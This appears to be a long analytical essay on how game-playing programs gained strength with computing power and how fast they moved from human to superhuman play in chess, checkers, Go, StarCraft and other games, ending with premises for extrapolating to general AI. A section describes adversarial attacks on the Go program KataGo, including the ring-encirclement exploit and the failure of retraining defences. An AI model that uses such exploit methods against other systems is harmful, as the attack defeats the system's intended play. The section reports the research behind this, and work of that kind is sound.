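Most people had expected each extra ply of search to add less playing strength than the last, and forecasts depend heavily on whether it does. In a newsgroup thread that Jouni Uski started before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, John Stanback supposed that a program rated 2200 at 1,000 positions a second would gain 70 points from the first doubling in speed and 10% less from each one after that. Under that assumption, the program would be rated only about 2763 after 16 doublings and could never pass 2900 on any computer. With a constant 70 points per doubling, it would reach 3320 after the same 16 doublings.

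The early experiments were too small to settle this. Belle's matches had 20 games each. If the deeper side scores 80% in 20 games, its true lead could be from about 90 to 640 points, a range far too wide to reveal a gradual decline. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, reported that each extra ply helped less than the one before in Othello and checkers, whereas a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring roughly 80%. They argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs searching up to 9 plies still make so many errors that match results don't show it. In the newsgroup thread, Junghanns added that the worse a program's chess knowledge, the more it gains from search and the later its returns start to shrink. Junghanns and Schaeffer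 (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, also called the apparently constant gain in chess misleading.

Heinz doubted their statistics, but his own experiment supported their conclusion. He had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, always with one side searching one ply deeper. The last column of the table gives his results in Elo, excluding draws.

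| Depths in plies | Wins for deeper side | Draws | Losses | Elo lead | Elo lead without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 | 231 |
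| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 | 191 |

An extra ply was worth half as much in the last row as in the second. Heinz was 95% confident that the gains at depths of 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those at 6 to 8. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had first thought.

Much of the decline comes from draws. The deeper side lost about as often at 12 plies as at 8, but many of its wins had turned into draws. In the games that weren't drawn, its advantage hardly changed between 8 and 11 plies. Leaving out draws is not obviously the right way to measure strength, as the earlier results from engine championships also showed, but the remaining games show that deeper search still helped the program outplay its copy.

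Tests on single positions support the same conclusion. Heinz reports that when the program Crafty analysed 347 positions, each extra ply between depths of 9 and 14 still changed its chosen move around 15–17% of the time, and that this rate hardly fell. So the program continued to find moves it rated higher, but they won fewer extra games.

Converting these gains from plies to computing power adds another uncertainty, because modern programs prune far more than alpha-beta alone allows. Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* reports Ed Schröder's estimate that searching one ply deeper takes his program ProDeo only about twice as long. Fritz 6's twelfth ply added 84 points per doubling of computing power if the program was as selective as ProDeo, but 33 if it searched like an ideal alpha-beta program.

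### How game length and draws reduce the gain

Each halving of a program's mistakes adds fewer points than the last when the opponent is perfect, as in the Othello example. The same happens between two imperfect players in a simple model. In this model, both sides make serious mistakes at random, the side with fewer mistakes wins, and equal numbers give a draw. The next table gives the results when one side makes half as many mistakes as the other on average.

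| Average mistakes per game | Draws | Score of better side | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 6% | 88% | 341 |
| 2 and 1 | 21% | 71% | 157 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 53% | 59% | 64 |
| 0.125 and 0.06 | 84% | 53% | 20 |

Halving a program's mistakes is decisive when mistakes are common, but it matters less when most games contain none, because the better side rarely gets a chance to show its superiority. This strength ceiling takes effect well before either side plays perfectly.

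The average number of mistakes in a game equals the chance of a mistake on each move times the number of moves on which a mistake is possible. Returns to computing power therefore stay high for longer in long games. This may explain why those returns differed between checkers and chess in the 1990s.

Martin Fierz, who wrote a checkers program, thought that the original tests with Chinook, the leading checkers program, had used too few games to prove that returns diminish. He repeated them with his own program in much longer matches and got a clear result. In a forum post, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) argued that checkers forces players to capture, so pieces disappear quickly and the game soon reaches positions that the program can look up in a database of solved endings. That leaves only the first 10 to 20 moves for mistakes. If searching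 ten plies deeper lets the program see the database ten moves sooner, it removes half of those chances for a mistake. He put the number of chances in chess at about 100, so the same gain would remove only a tenth of them.

Fierz concluded that chess would not show the same diminishing returns from deeper search. Heinz's results had already cast doubt on this, since returns in Fritz 6 were shrinking at depths where almost every chess game was still far from a solved ending. A long game delays the decline but can't prevent it once programs make so few mistakes that most games end in draws.

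Guid and Bratko had three chess programs analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the benefit of searching deeper depended on how good the position was for the player and on the quality of the program's evaluation function.

### Old engines on new hardware and new engines on old

Self-play measures how much one program gains from better hardware. Comparing the effects of hardware and software requires running programs on computers from different periods. In 2021 Hippke ran old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones, and published the results on the forum LessWrong.

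For the first test, Hippke repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, and played each version against the one with twice as much time. The full-strength version examined 17.5 million positions a move and was rated 3302. After twelve halvings, the engine examined 4,300 positions a move and was rated 1903. The table groups the steps reported in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

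| Positions per move | Rating range | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

A doubling of computing power gained about nine times as many points at the slow end as at the fast end. The individual steps are noisy, and some matches had only 100 games, but the difference is too large to be an accident. How the gain changes with speed depends on the engine. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, the gain stayed above 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions a move, whereas Stockfish 8's had fallen below that by about 1 million. A reader of the post asked whether developers optimise their engines for certain speeds. Hippke answered that nobody tunes an engine for very slow computers, so the steep losses at the slow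 end may partly come from running Stockfish at speeds its developers didn't care about.

Hippke used these results to estimate how early a modern engine could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC. In 2020 Hippke put the date at 1994, on a 100 MHz 486, and in 2021 revised it to 1997. The programs people actually had reached that level in about 2006. Hippke calls the difference of roughly ten years a hardware overhang, meaning that computers were fast enough for champion-level chess long before anyone wrote the software to exploit them.

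The benchmark results for old PCs that Hippke found online fit the earlier date better. The ladder of ratings reaches Kasparov's 2851 at about 83,000 positions a move. At 22.5 seconds a move, the pace of the games behind the reference rating, that requires 3,700 positions a second. Stockfish 8 examined 1,000 a second on a 386 from 1989 and 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995, so a PC from about 1994 would have been enough. At the slower pace of a world championship match, an even older one might have been enough. But Hippke warns that the speeds of old machines could be wrong by a factor of a few, and early PCs had little memory. Engine ratings are also not on quite the same scale as Kasparov's.

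Even if the date is right, programmers in 1994 might not have been able to write Stockfish 8. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on 1994 computers. Part of the software's advantage therefore came from the computing power used to develop it, much as Logistello's evaluation function depended on millions of training positions.

The second test reversed the setup, running an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke first played Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match gives only a lower limit on the rating gap, about 1,100 points.

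Hippke then compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, but good home processors had become only about eight times as fast over that period. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. That is 50% of the 379-point gap between the versions in an independent rating list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' own tests. Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30% to 50% of recent progress in computer chess and software explains the rest.

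These percentages probably overstate hardware's share a little. The developers' tests compare versions on equal hardware, and the independent list apparently does too. If so, the gaps of 631 points in the developers' tests and 379 on the independent list measure software alone, and the gain from faster processors must be added to them. Hardware's share of the total would then be 189/(189 + 379), or 33%, on the independent list and 23% on the developers' figures. Counting doublings of computing power gives a similar answer. Better software was worth five doublings (a factor of 32) and faster hardware three (a factor of 8), so hardware supplied three-eighths of the progress. All these estimates are based on one family of engines and on games of 30 seconds or less.

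### Players that learn

Most of the programs discussed so far use nearly all their computing power while they play, but newer ones use much of it beforehand, in training. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search improves on the suggestions. Training then adjusts the network to agree with the search and with the results of the games. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that AlphaGo, an earlier program that combined networks with search, surpassed humans at Go while examining orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

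In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how playing strength changes with the computing power used in training. The game was Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits this purpose because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and played the versions against each other. At first, extra training didn't raise the best rating. Then the rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, until play was perfect.

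Board size changed where the improvement started and ended, but not how fast playing strength rose with computing power. Each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points. A program therefore has more room to improve in a larger game.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated this kind of experiment with Connect Four and with Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They also explained what a constant gain per tenfold increase means for results. If the rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in computing power C, the Elo formula gives player i an expected score against player j of

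E = 1/(1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α), where α = c/400

So only the ratio of the two players' computing power matters. The next table shows the formula's results for a player with twice as much training as its opponent.

| Game | Elo per tenfold increase in training | Expected score with twice the training |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 220 | 59% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain why additional training compute improved play so much more in Hex than in their two games. They suggested that the games might be fundamentally different, or that Jones's networks benefited from growing deeper as well as wider, while their own only grew wider. In both of their games, the gain stayed constant until the program played almost perfectly.

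More computing power can also make a learned player worse if its designers use it badly. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of increasing size on checkers and on Oware, a game played by moving seeds between pits. Playing strength rose with size and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the peak wasn't the highest strength possible. Games of checkers and Oware end in a fairly small set of similar positions, so these positions appear very often in the training data. The larger networks learned these late positions better but got worse at early positions, which mattered more for the result.

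*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that steady gains from training extend to single-player games. The researchers trained programs on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get an Elo-style rating, they had pairs of programs play the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in training on Starpilot and by 224 on Craftax, and the researchers could predict the ratings of runs up to 100 times larger from small experiments. Average game scores did not allow such predictions. But they argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment, because in Craftax the best network size did not rise steadily with computing power.

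These figures are close to the 242 and 246 points that Thompson and colleagues found for chess and Go, but this is probably a coincidence. The video-game figures describe training with one method, whereas the chess and Go figures describe computing power used during play and include the effect of sixty years of better software. The figure for Hex is 500 points, about twice as high.

Programs that learn the game also play better with more computing power per move, but the returns shrink. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess program for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, then tested the finished network with different amounts of search. Without any search, its rating was 1658 on a scale based on games against Stockfish 13. It rose to 2456 with 100 searches per move, 2925 with 1,000, 3114 with 10,000 and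 3251 with 100,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 searches therefore added less: 469 points, then 189, then 137. Part of this decline may come from how Braun sped up the larger searches, which explored up to 16 lines at once, each chosen before the results of the others were available.

Training and search can partly replace each other. On the 9-by-9 Hex board, Jones found that a network with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Jones had expected search to take much less computing power than this. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's judgement in every position. But a developer trains the network once, while the program searches on every move, so extra training saves computing power overall if the program plays enough games.

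### How the estimates fit together

Doubling the computing power a chess engine uses in play has added anywhere from 24 to 225 points to its strength, so no single figure can be right for chess. The gain depends mostly on how strong the program already is. Weak programs on slow computers make many mistakes that extra search can remove, which is why Belle and Zugzwang gained about 100 points per doubling, with no clear decline over successive doublings. Strong engines on fast computers gain much less, mostly because they draw more often.

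These diminishing returns are compatible with the straight line that Thompson and colleagues found across six decades, because their line connects different programs. Each program's curve flattens as its computer gets faster, and then better software starts a new curve from a higher level. The best programs of successive periods can therefore gain a steady 73 points per doubling of computing power, even though no single program would have done so throughout.

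Self-play also exaggerates the gains, because Tomic's point about games between similar programs applies even more strongly to games between two copies of the same program. In Hippke's comparison, the gap between two Stockfish versions was 1.7 times as large in the developers' own tests as on the list with many engines. If the same factor applied to Belle, its gain of 85 to 96 points per doubling would shrink to between 50 and 60.

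This allows a rough estimate of how much of the programs' improvement came from hardware in the period when they caught up with humans. The computing power of chess programs grew 38% a year, doubling about every 2.15 years. At 50 to 60 points per doubling, hardware would have added 23 to 28 points a year, roughly two-thirds of the 37.6 that programs gained. The correction comes from a single pair of modern engines, so the true share could easily be half or nearly all. But it was probably higher than the one-third or so that Hippke's results imply for 2013 to 2021, when home processors doubled in speed only every 2.7 years and each doubling added fewer points.

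Chess programs overtook human champions while extra computing power still added a lot of strength. Stockfish 8 gained about 100 rating points per doubling of computing power just above Kasparov's level, and Fritz 6, an ancestor of the programs that drew with Kramnik and Kasparov, still gained strength from searching a twelfth ply. At 100 points per doubling and one doubling every two years, faster hardware alone would take a program from 200 points below a champion to 200 above in eight years. If the best humans had played at around 3250, where Stockfish 8 gained only 24 points per doubling, the same gain would have taken about 33 years.

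## How long other games took to pass from human level to machine dominance

Between 1989 and 2006, chess programs went from losing to the world champion to beating him. The next table gives four dates for each of seven games, for judging whether that pace was typical. "Competent play" means play at least as good as a human beginner's. A question mark means the date is uncertain.

| Game | Competent play | First win over a champion or top professional | First match victory | Last serious human success |
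|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | By 1980 | 1980 | 1997 | 1994? |
| Chess | 1957? | 1996 | 1997 | 2005 |
| Checkers | 1956–1961? | 1992 | 1994 | 1994 |
| Backgammon | By 1979 | 1979 | 1979 | 1998 |
| Scrabble | By 1986 | 1986? | 1998 | 1997 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2016 | 2016 | 2017? |
| StarCraft | 1998? | 2018 | 2018 | 2019? |

In most of these games, programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level. AI Impacts estimates that this took about 49 years in chess, 38 in checkers and 21 in StarCraft, and more than 30 in Go. The time from a program's first win over a top player to the last human success varied much more, from one year in Go to two in checkers, nine in chess and nineteen in backgammon.

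The Othello dates are among the least certain. Before the 1997 match, Buro tested BILL, the program that had decisively beaten Brian Rose, and found it only about as strong as Logistello limited to a three-ply search, a level he called mediocre by the human standards of the time. This makes it more likely that programs caught up with the champions around 1990 than in 1981.

### Checkers

In the early 1960s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) quotes a later account that Nealey did not win that title until 1966. Press reports still claimed, based on the game, that Samuel had solved checkers, and most researchers moved on to chess. In the 1970s, a team at Duke University wrote a strong program that they thought might be one of the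 ten best players in the world. The world champion, Marion Tinsley, replied that such programs might consider a lot of positions but "do not see much".

Marion Tinsley lost only seven of the thousands of checkers games he played in the last 45 years of his life (Schaeffer, 1996, *Marion Tinsley*). Jonathan Schaeffer led the University of Alberta team that began work on the program Chinook in 1989. In 1990, Chinook came second to Tinsley in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. In an exhibition match that year, Tinsley won one game and drew thirteen. When Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move in the game Chinook lost, Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching 20 plies ahead and evaluated its position as better. It would have needed to search 60 plies ahead to find that Tinsley was right.

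The American and English checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley resigned the title and played Chinook anyway, in London in August 1992. He won four games, lost two and drew 33, equivalent to a lead of only 18 Elo points. In *Man Versus Machine*, Schaeffer writes that he had publicly predicted Chinook would lose 4–0 or 5–1 and privately feared worse. Three of Chinook's losses came from mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. Schaeffer also found that a computer twice as fast would have drawn the fifth game, though he called this observation silly because a deeper search would eventually correct any mistake.

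For its rematch with Tinsley, Chinook had twice as many processors as before, each five times as fast, and twelve times as much opening knowledge. In April 1994 it won a test match against Derek Oldbury, who held the official world title after Tinsley's resignation, with three wins and nine draws. The rematch began in Boston that August and produced six draws, in one of which Tinsley had to find the only line that avoided defeat. He then withdrew because of ill health, and doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later. Chinook became champion by forfeit, and Tinsley died in April 1995.

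Six draws are weak evidence of who was stronger. In the 1992 match 85% of the games were drawn, and at that rate two players would draw six in a row more than a third of the time. Chinook's other games are better evidence. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and lost one, to Don Lafferty, because of a programming error. Schaeffer considered Lafferty the second-best human player. Chinook drew its first title match with him in August 1994 and won the second in January 1995, with one win and 31 draws.

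When the checkers program Chinook retired in 1997, it was rated 200 points above the best human. Programs seem to have gone from slightly behind to far ahead within five years, but part of that change came from the death of Tinsley, who had been much better than any other human.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, July 2007) announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The team worked from both ends of the game. One set of programs calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. Another searched forward from the start until each line of play that mattered to the proof reached one of those positions. Faster computers made this possible. Computing the results for positions with up to eight pieces had taken from 1989 to 1996, but in 2001 the team could do the same work in a month.

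The solution guarantees that the program never loses from the starting position. It doesn't show whether Tinsley or Chinook was better in 1994, but it does correct some long-standing human judgements. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, masters had believed for 97 years that White always won a certain position, and Chinook refuted this in less than a second.

### Go

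In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, and nobody had found a fast formula for judging a position, so alpha-beta search worked badly. The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs passed beginner level some time before 1987 and the best human in 2017.

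Go has an unusually good record of the years between human level and machine dominance, because a weaker player can place several stones before the game starts as a handicap. The website computer-go.info lists games between humans and leading programs since 1986, and the next table gives a selection.

| Date | Program | Human opponent | Handicap stones | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young amateurs | 17 | Won 3–0 |
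| 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 | Won 2–1 |
| 2000 | Wulu | Three trainee professionals | 9 | Lost 0–3 |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim | 9 | Won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 | Won |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho | 4 | Won |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | None | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | None | Won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | None | Won 3–0 |

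Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts such games on one scale by treating each handicap stone as one amateur grade. By this measure, programs gained about five grades between HandTalk in 1997 and MoGo in 2008, or roughly one every two years. They gained the next five or six in less than four years. Progress then seemed to stop, because the best programs still needed about four stones against top professionals in early 2015. A year later, AlphaGo beat a top professional without a handicap. Most of these results are single games, so the steps are approximate.

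A change of method came just before each of the two periods of fast progress. The first was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with random or partly random moves and counts how often each side wins, instead of scoring the position with a formula. It then spends more of its search on the moves that have done well so far. The second came in late 2014, when programmers began to use neural networks trained to recognise good moves and positions.

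According to computer-go.info, extra processing power hardly improved Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs used it to search deeper. Monte Carlo search changed this because it could spread its simulated games over many processors, so Go programs could suddenly use years of hardware progress. MoGo ran on 3,200 processor cores when it beat Kim. Leading programs played an exhibition on ordinary laptops in November 2014, but AlphaGo later used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui, plus either 48 or 176 graphics chips (the website gives both numbers).

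New methods and far more computing power therefore arrived together, and AlphaGo's results alone don't show how much each contributed. Results from another program, Zen, help a little to distinguish their effects. In March 2016, Zen beat the veteran professional Koichi Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap. Later that year, it won one of three games against Chikun Cho without a handicap, running on a server with two processors and four graphics cards. Zen had improved by perhaps two or three grades within a year, on much less hardware than AlphaGo had used. Its hardware had improved too, but the newly published methods probably contributed more to this improvement.

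Hardly anyone expected the last step to champion-level Go to be so quick. In 2001, specialists thought it was many decades away. Even after the Fan Hui match, an expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) said that Deep Blue's achievement still ranked higher in absolute performance because it had beaten the best human, but added that superhuman Go now seemed "quite likely" to be within reach. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two months later.

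An equal player would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, so the Lee match alone left some doubt. Grace removes most of that doubt with an indirect argument. A new version of AlphaGo, announced in October 2017, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, in May. That is a lead of about 363 Elo points. So even if the May version had been 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, despite winning all three of their games, the October version would have been his equal. The argument assumes that a program's lead over its predecessor carries over to games against humans, which the attacks described below call into question.

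Humans could still beat other leading Go programs in 2017. In a tournament that March, two of the three top professionals who played DeepZenGo beat it. The best program went from needing a four-stone handicap to beating the best human in about two years, and its rivals took slightly longer.

### StarCraft

StarCraft is a video game in which players build bases and armies and give orders in real time, seeing only part of the map. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. The period runs from 1998, when the game came out, to December 2018, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0.

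Both ends of this estimate are weak. The starting date rests on private conversations with programmers, who thought that as soon as the game came out, someone could have written a program able to beat a new player. That date is also for the original StarCraft, whereas AlphaStar played its sequel, StarCraft II. At the other end, MaNa had finished only about 13th in that year's championship standings. Korzekwa labels the range "beginner to superhuman" in a table but says in the text only that AlphaStar had reached roughly a high professional level.

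Unlike board games, StarCraft also tests physical speed, because players have to carry out their plans by hand with hundreds of clicks and keystrokes a minute. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. The date is 2018 if a program only has to win under the ordinary rules, but AlphaStar's wins that year don't settle whether it could win without superhuman control.

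*Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* (Young, 2019) describes a further game in early 2019, which MaNa won. Later that year, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the game's European servers, where it reached the rank of grandmaster and placed in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. About 135 players in Europe alone could still have been better. Neither result included a match against the world champion, so StarCraft's place in the table is less secure than that of Go or checkers. AlphaStar reached professional level, but these results don't show how far it was from the very best players.

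### Backgammon, Scrabble and card games

Chance makes match results harder to interpret. In 1979 Hans Berliner's backgammon program, BKG 9.8, beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 on points over five games. Berliner later analysed the games and concluded that Villa had played better. The program had chosen the wrong move in 8 of its 73 real decisions but had lucky rolls.

In 1998, the program TD-Gammon lost to another world champion, Malcolm Davis, by eight points over 100 games. Analysis by both sides suggested that it might have played at a superhuman level apart from one blunder, which probably lost it the match. An earlier program had beaten a champion long before programs were good enough to do so reliably, so the match results suggest almost the reverse of the true order. TD-Gammon had learned mainly by playing about 1.5 million games against itself, so backgammon programs also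 relied on a new method long before Go programs did.

In Scrabble, the program Maven had an advantage from the start because it knew every word in the dictionary. It finished second in a strong human tournament in December 1986, with eight wins and two losses. In 1998 it beat a team of the world champion and the runner-up 6–3, then beat Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America, 9–5. A program only as strong as these opponents would still win 15 or more of the 23 games about one time in ten. An analysis of the moves in the Logan match is much more convincing. It found that Maven lost an average of nine points a game through mistakes, while Logan lost 40. Maven's developer invited anyone who doubted its superiority to play it, and nobody accepted. Scrabble programs may have passed the champions years before 1998, but nobody tested this properly.

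Bridge combines two skills, bidding and playing the cards, and programs improved at them unevenly. In 1990 the champion Zia Mahmood offered a million pounds for a program that could beat him. Eight years later, he and Michael Rosenberg narrowly beat Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB over 14 deals, and Mahmood withdrew the offer. In a contest of card play that year, GIB finished 12th among 35 leading players. Nearly half the points it lost came from failing to interpret the bidding correctly. Any date for human-level bridge therefore depends on which skill is counted.

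Luck affects poker results even more, so it takes many hands to show which player is better. In 1984 a program called Orac held its own against world champions in a few short games, but commercial poker programs were still only intermediate players in 2001. A convincing result came in 2017, when Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

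A program can beat every human in ordinary play and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. An early example of such a weakness comes from HandTalk, which beat trainee professionals in 1997 when they gave it an 11-stone handicap. A year later, the amateur Jean-loup Gailly, about ten grades weaker than the trainees, gave it 17 stones and still won, after spending many games looking for its weaknesses. By computer-go.info's conversion, HandTalk played about 15 grades worse against him than against opponents who barely knew it, though his commercial copy may have been a weaker version.

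People expected the later programs not to have such flaws. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a test of this on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it, and loses all the stones in it at once.

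The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, enough for superhuman play, according to the research's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions a move. Yet the attacking program loses to ordinary amateurs, who see what it is doing. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

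The Elo formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. These results don't fit that assumption. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above it. But KataGo is far above the human champions, and they are far above the amateurs who beat the attacker, so no set of Elo ratings can fit all of these results.

KataGo's developer began training it against the attack in December 2022, using positions from such games. This stopped the original attack, but *Beyond the Board* reports that a modified version beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when the network examined 4,096 positions a move, and in 27% when it examined 65,536. Researchers also found an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. According to *Positional adversarial training*, this attack won 91%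 of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training a new attacker and training the defender against it, over many rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the original design caused the blind spot. Attackers beat both. More search sometimes helped a great deal. *Iterated adversarial training* describes an attack that won 81% of games against the repeatedly retrained program when the program searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

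More search did not protect KataGo itself from attack. Its developer added positions from the new attacks to its training in February 2024, and researchers then trained another attacker. This attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when the network searched 65,536 positions a move. The first attack had won 97.3% of games, so the defence had made the weakness harder to exploit. But attackers needed much less computing power than defenders. Retraining the attacker against the first defence took 8% of the computing power used for that defence.

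The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program should not be called superhuman if strong humans can beat it. The dispute is partly about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman by any measure against opponents who play normal Go, but not against one who has studied it and may try as often as they like. The second standard is much harder to meet, and ordinary matches rarely test it. Kasparov, for example, never had the chance to study Deep Blue's recent games. Solved games are an exception, because a program that follows the checkers proof cannot lose from the starting position, whatever its opponent knows about it.

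### Which games people count, and when they look

The games in the table are famous partly because machines won them, so they are poor evidence of how often programs stall. A fairer test uses a list made before the results were known. In 2001, specialists named bridge, Go, poker and shogi (Japanese chess) as major games in which the best humans were still clearly ahead, and expected programs to take a few decades to reach champion level at shogi. By the end of 2017, programs had beaten top professionals at Go, shogi and two-player poker, but there had been no comparable match in bridge. Machine wins in three of the four games within 16 years suggest that the pattern isn't just a result of picking the games afterwards, though these were still games that researchers had found worth working on.

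Other games rarely appear in such comparisons. Octi was designed to resist computers by giving players a huge choice of moves and letting them change what their pieces can do. If few people play a game, there is no strong human standard to measure programs against and little reason to write a good one.

The time programs took to go from beginner to champion level includes years when almost nobody was working on them. AI Impacts gives 38 years for checkers, but researchers largely neglected the game for more than two of those decades after false reports that Samuel had solved it. Chinook drew six games with Tinsley five years after the project began. With steady effort, programs might have reached champion level in checkers much earlier, though probably not on the computers of the 1970s. In Go, a Taiwanese foundation offered 40 million Taiwanese dollars, more than a million US dollars, for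 a program that could win an even match against trainee professionals. When the offer ended in 2000, programs still lost with a nine-stone handicap.

Matches need money, permission and a willing opponent, so the first recorded victory can come well after a program became strong enough to win. The clearest case is the gap between Othello matches from 1980 to 1997. After a decisive defeat, the money and interest usually disappear. Ron King challenged Chinook in 1995, but nobody sponsored the match. The essayist vazquez nunez writes that human chess has flourished online, while at most a few hundred people follow the yearly computer championship live.

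Both delays tend to make the crossing period look too short. The record omits years when programs were already winning some games, because matches were held late, and years when humans could still have won some, because of early retirement. The Go attacks are an example of the second problem. A human beat top programs again five years after 2017, when most people thought the contest had ended, because somebody had gone back to look for a way to do it.

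## Arguments for and against extending the pattern to general AI

In about a decade, chess programs went from usually losing to the world champion to usually beating him. Go programs took about two years to go from needing four handicap stones to beating the top-ranked player. To expect the same of AI in research, medicine or management, a forecaster has to accept something like these four premises:

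1. The inputs to AI, such as computing power, keep growing exponentially.
2. Ability rises steadily as the inputs grow.
3. The gap between a competent human and an outstanding one is small compared with the yearly rise in ability.
4. The ceiling on ability lies far above the best humans.

If all four are true, AI will surpass the best humans at a task within a few years of matching competent ones. This conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is false. For example, AI could stall at any level if its inputs stopped growing, and it couldn't surpass experts who already perform a task about as well as possible.

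Even in chess, programs moved quickly only through the top of the human range. They reached the level of an average American tournament player in 1968 but did not pass the human record until 2006. Anyone who had expected them in 1968 to surpass the best humans soon would have been wrong by decades. The time from competent to superhuman play therefore depends heavily on how good a player must be to count as "competent".

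### Growth in computing power and growth in ability

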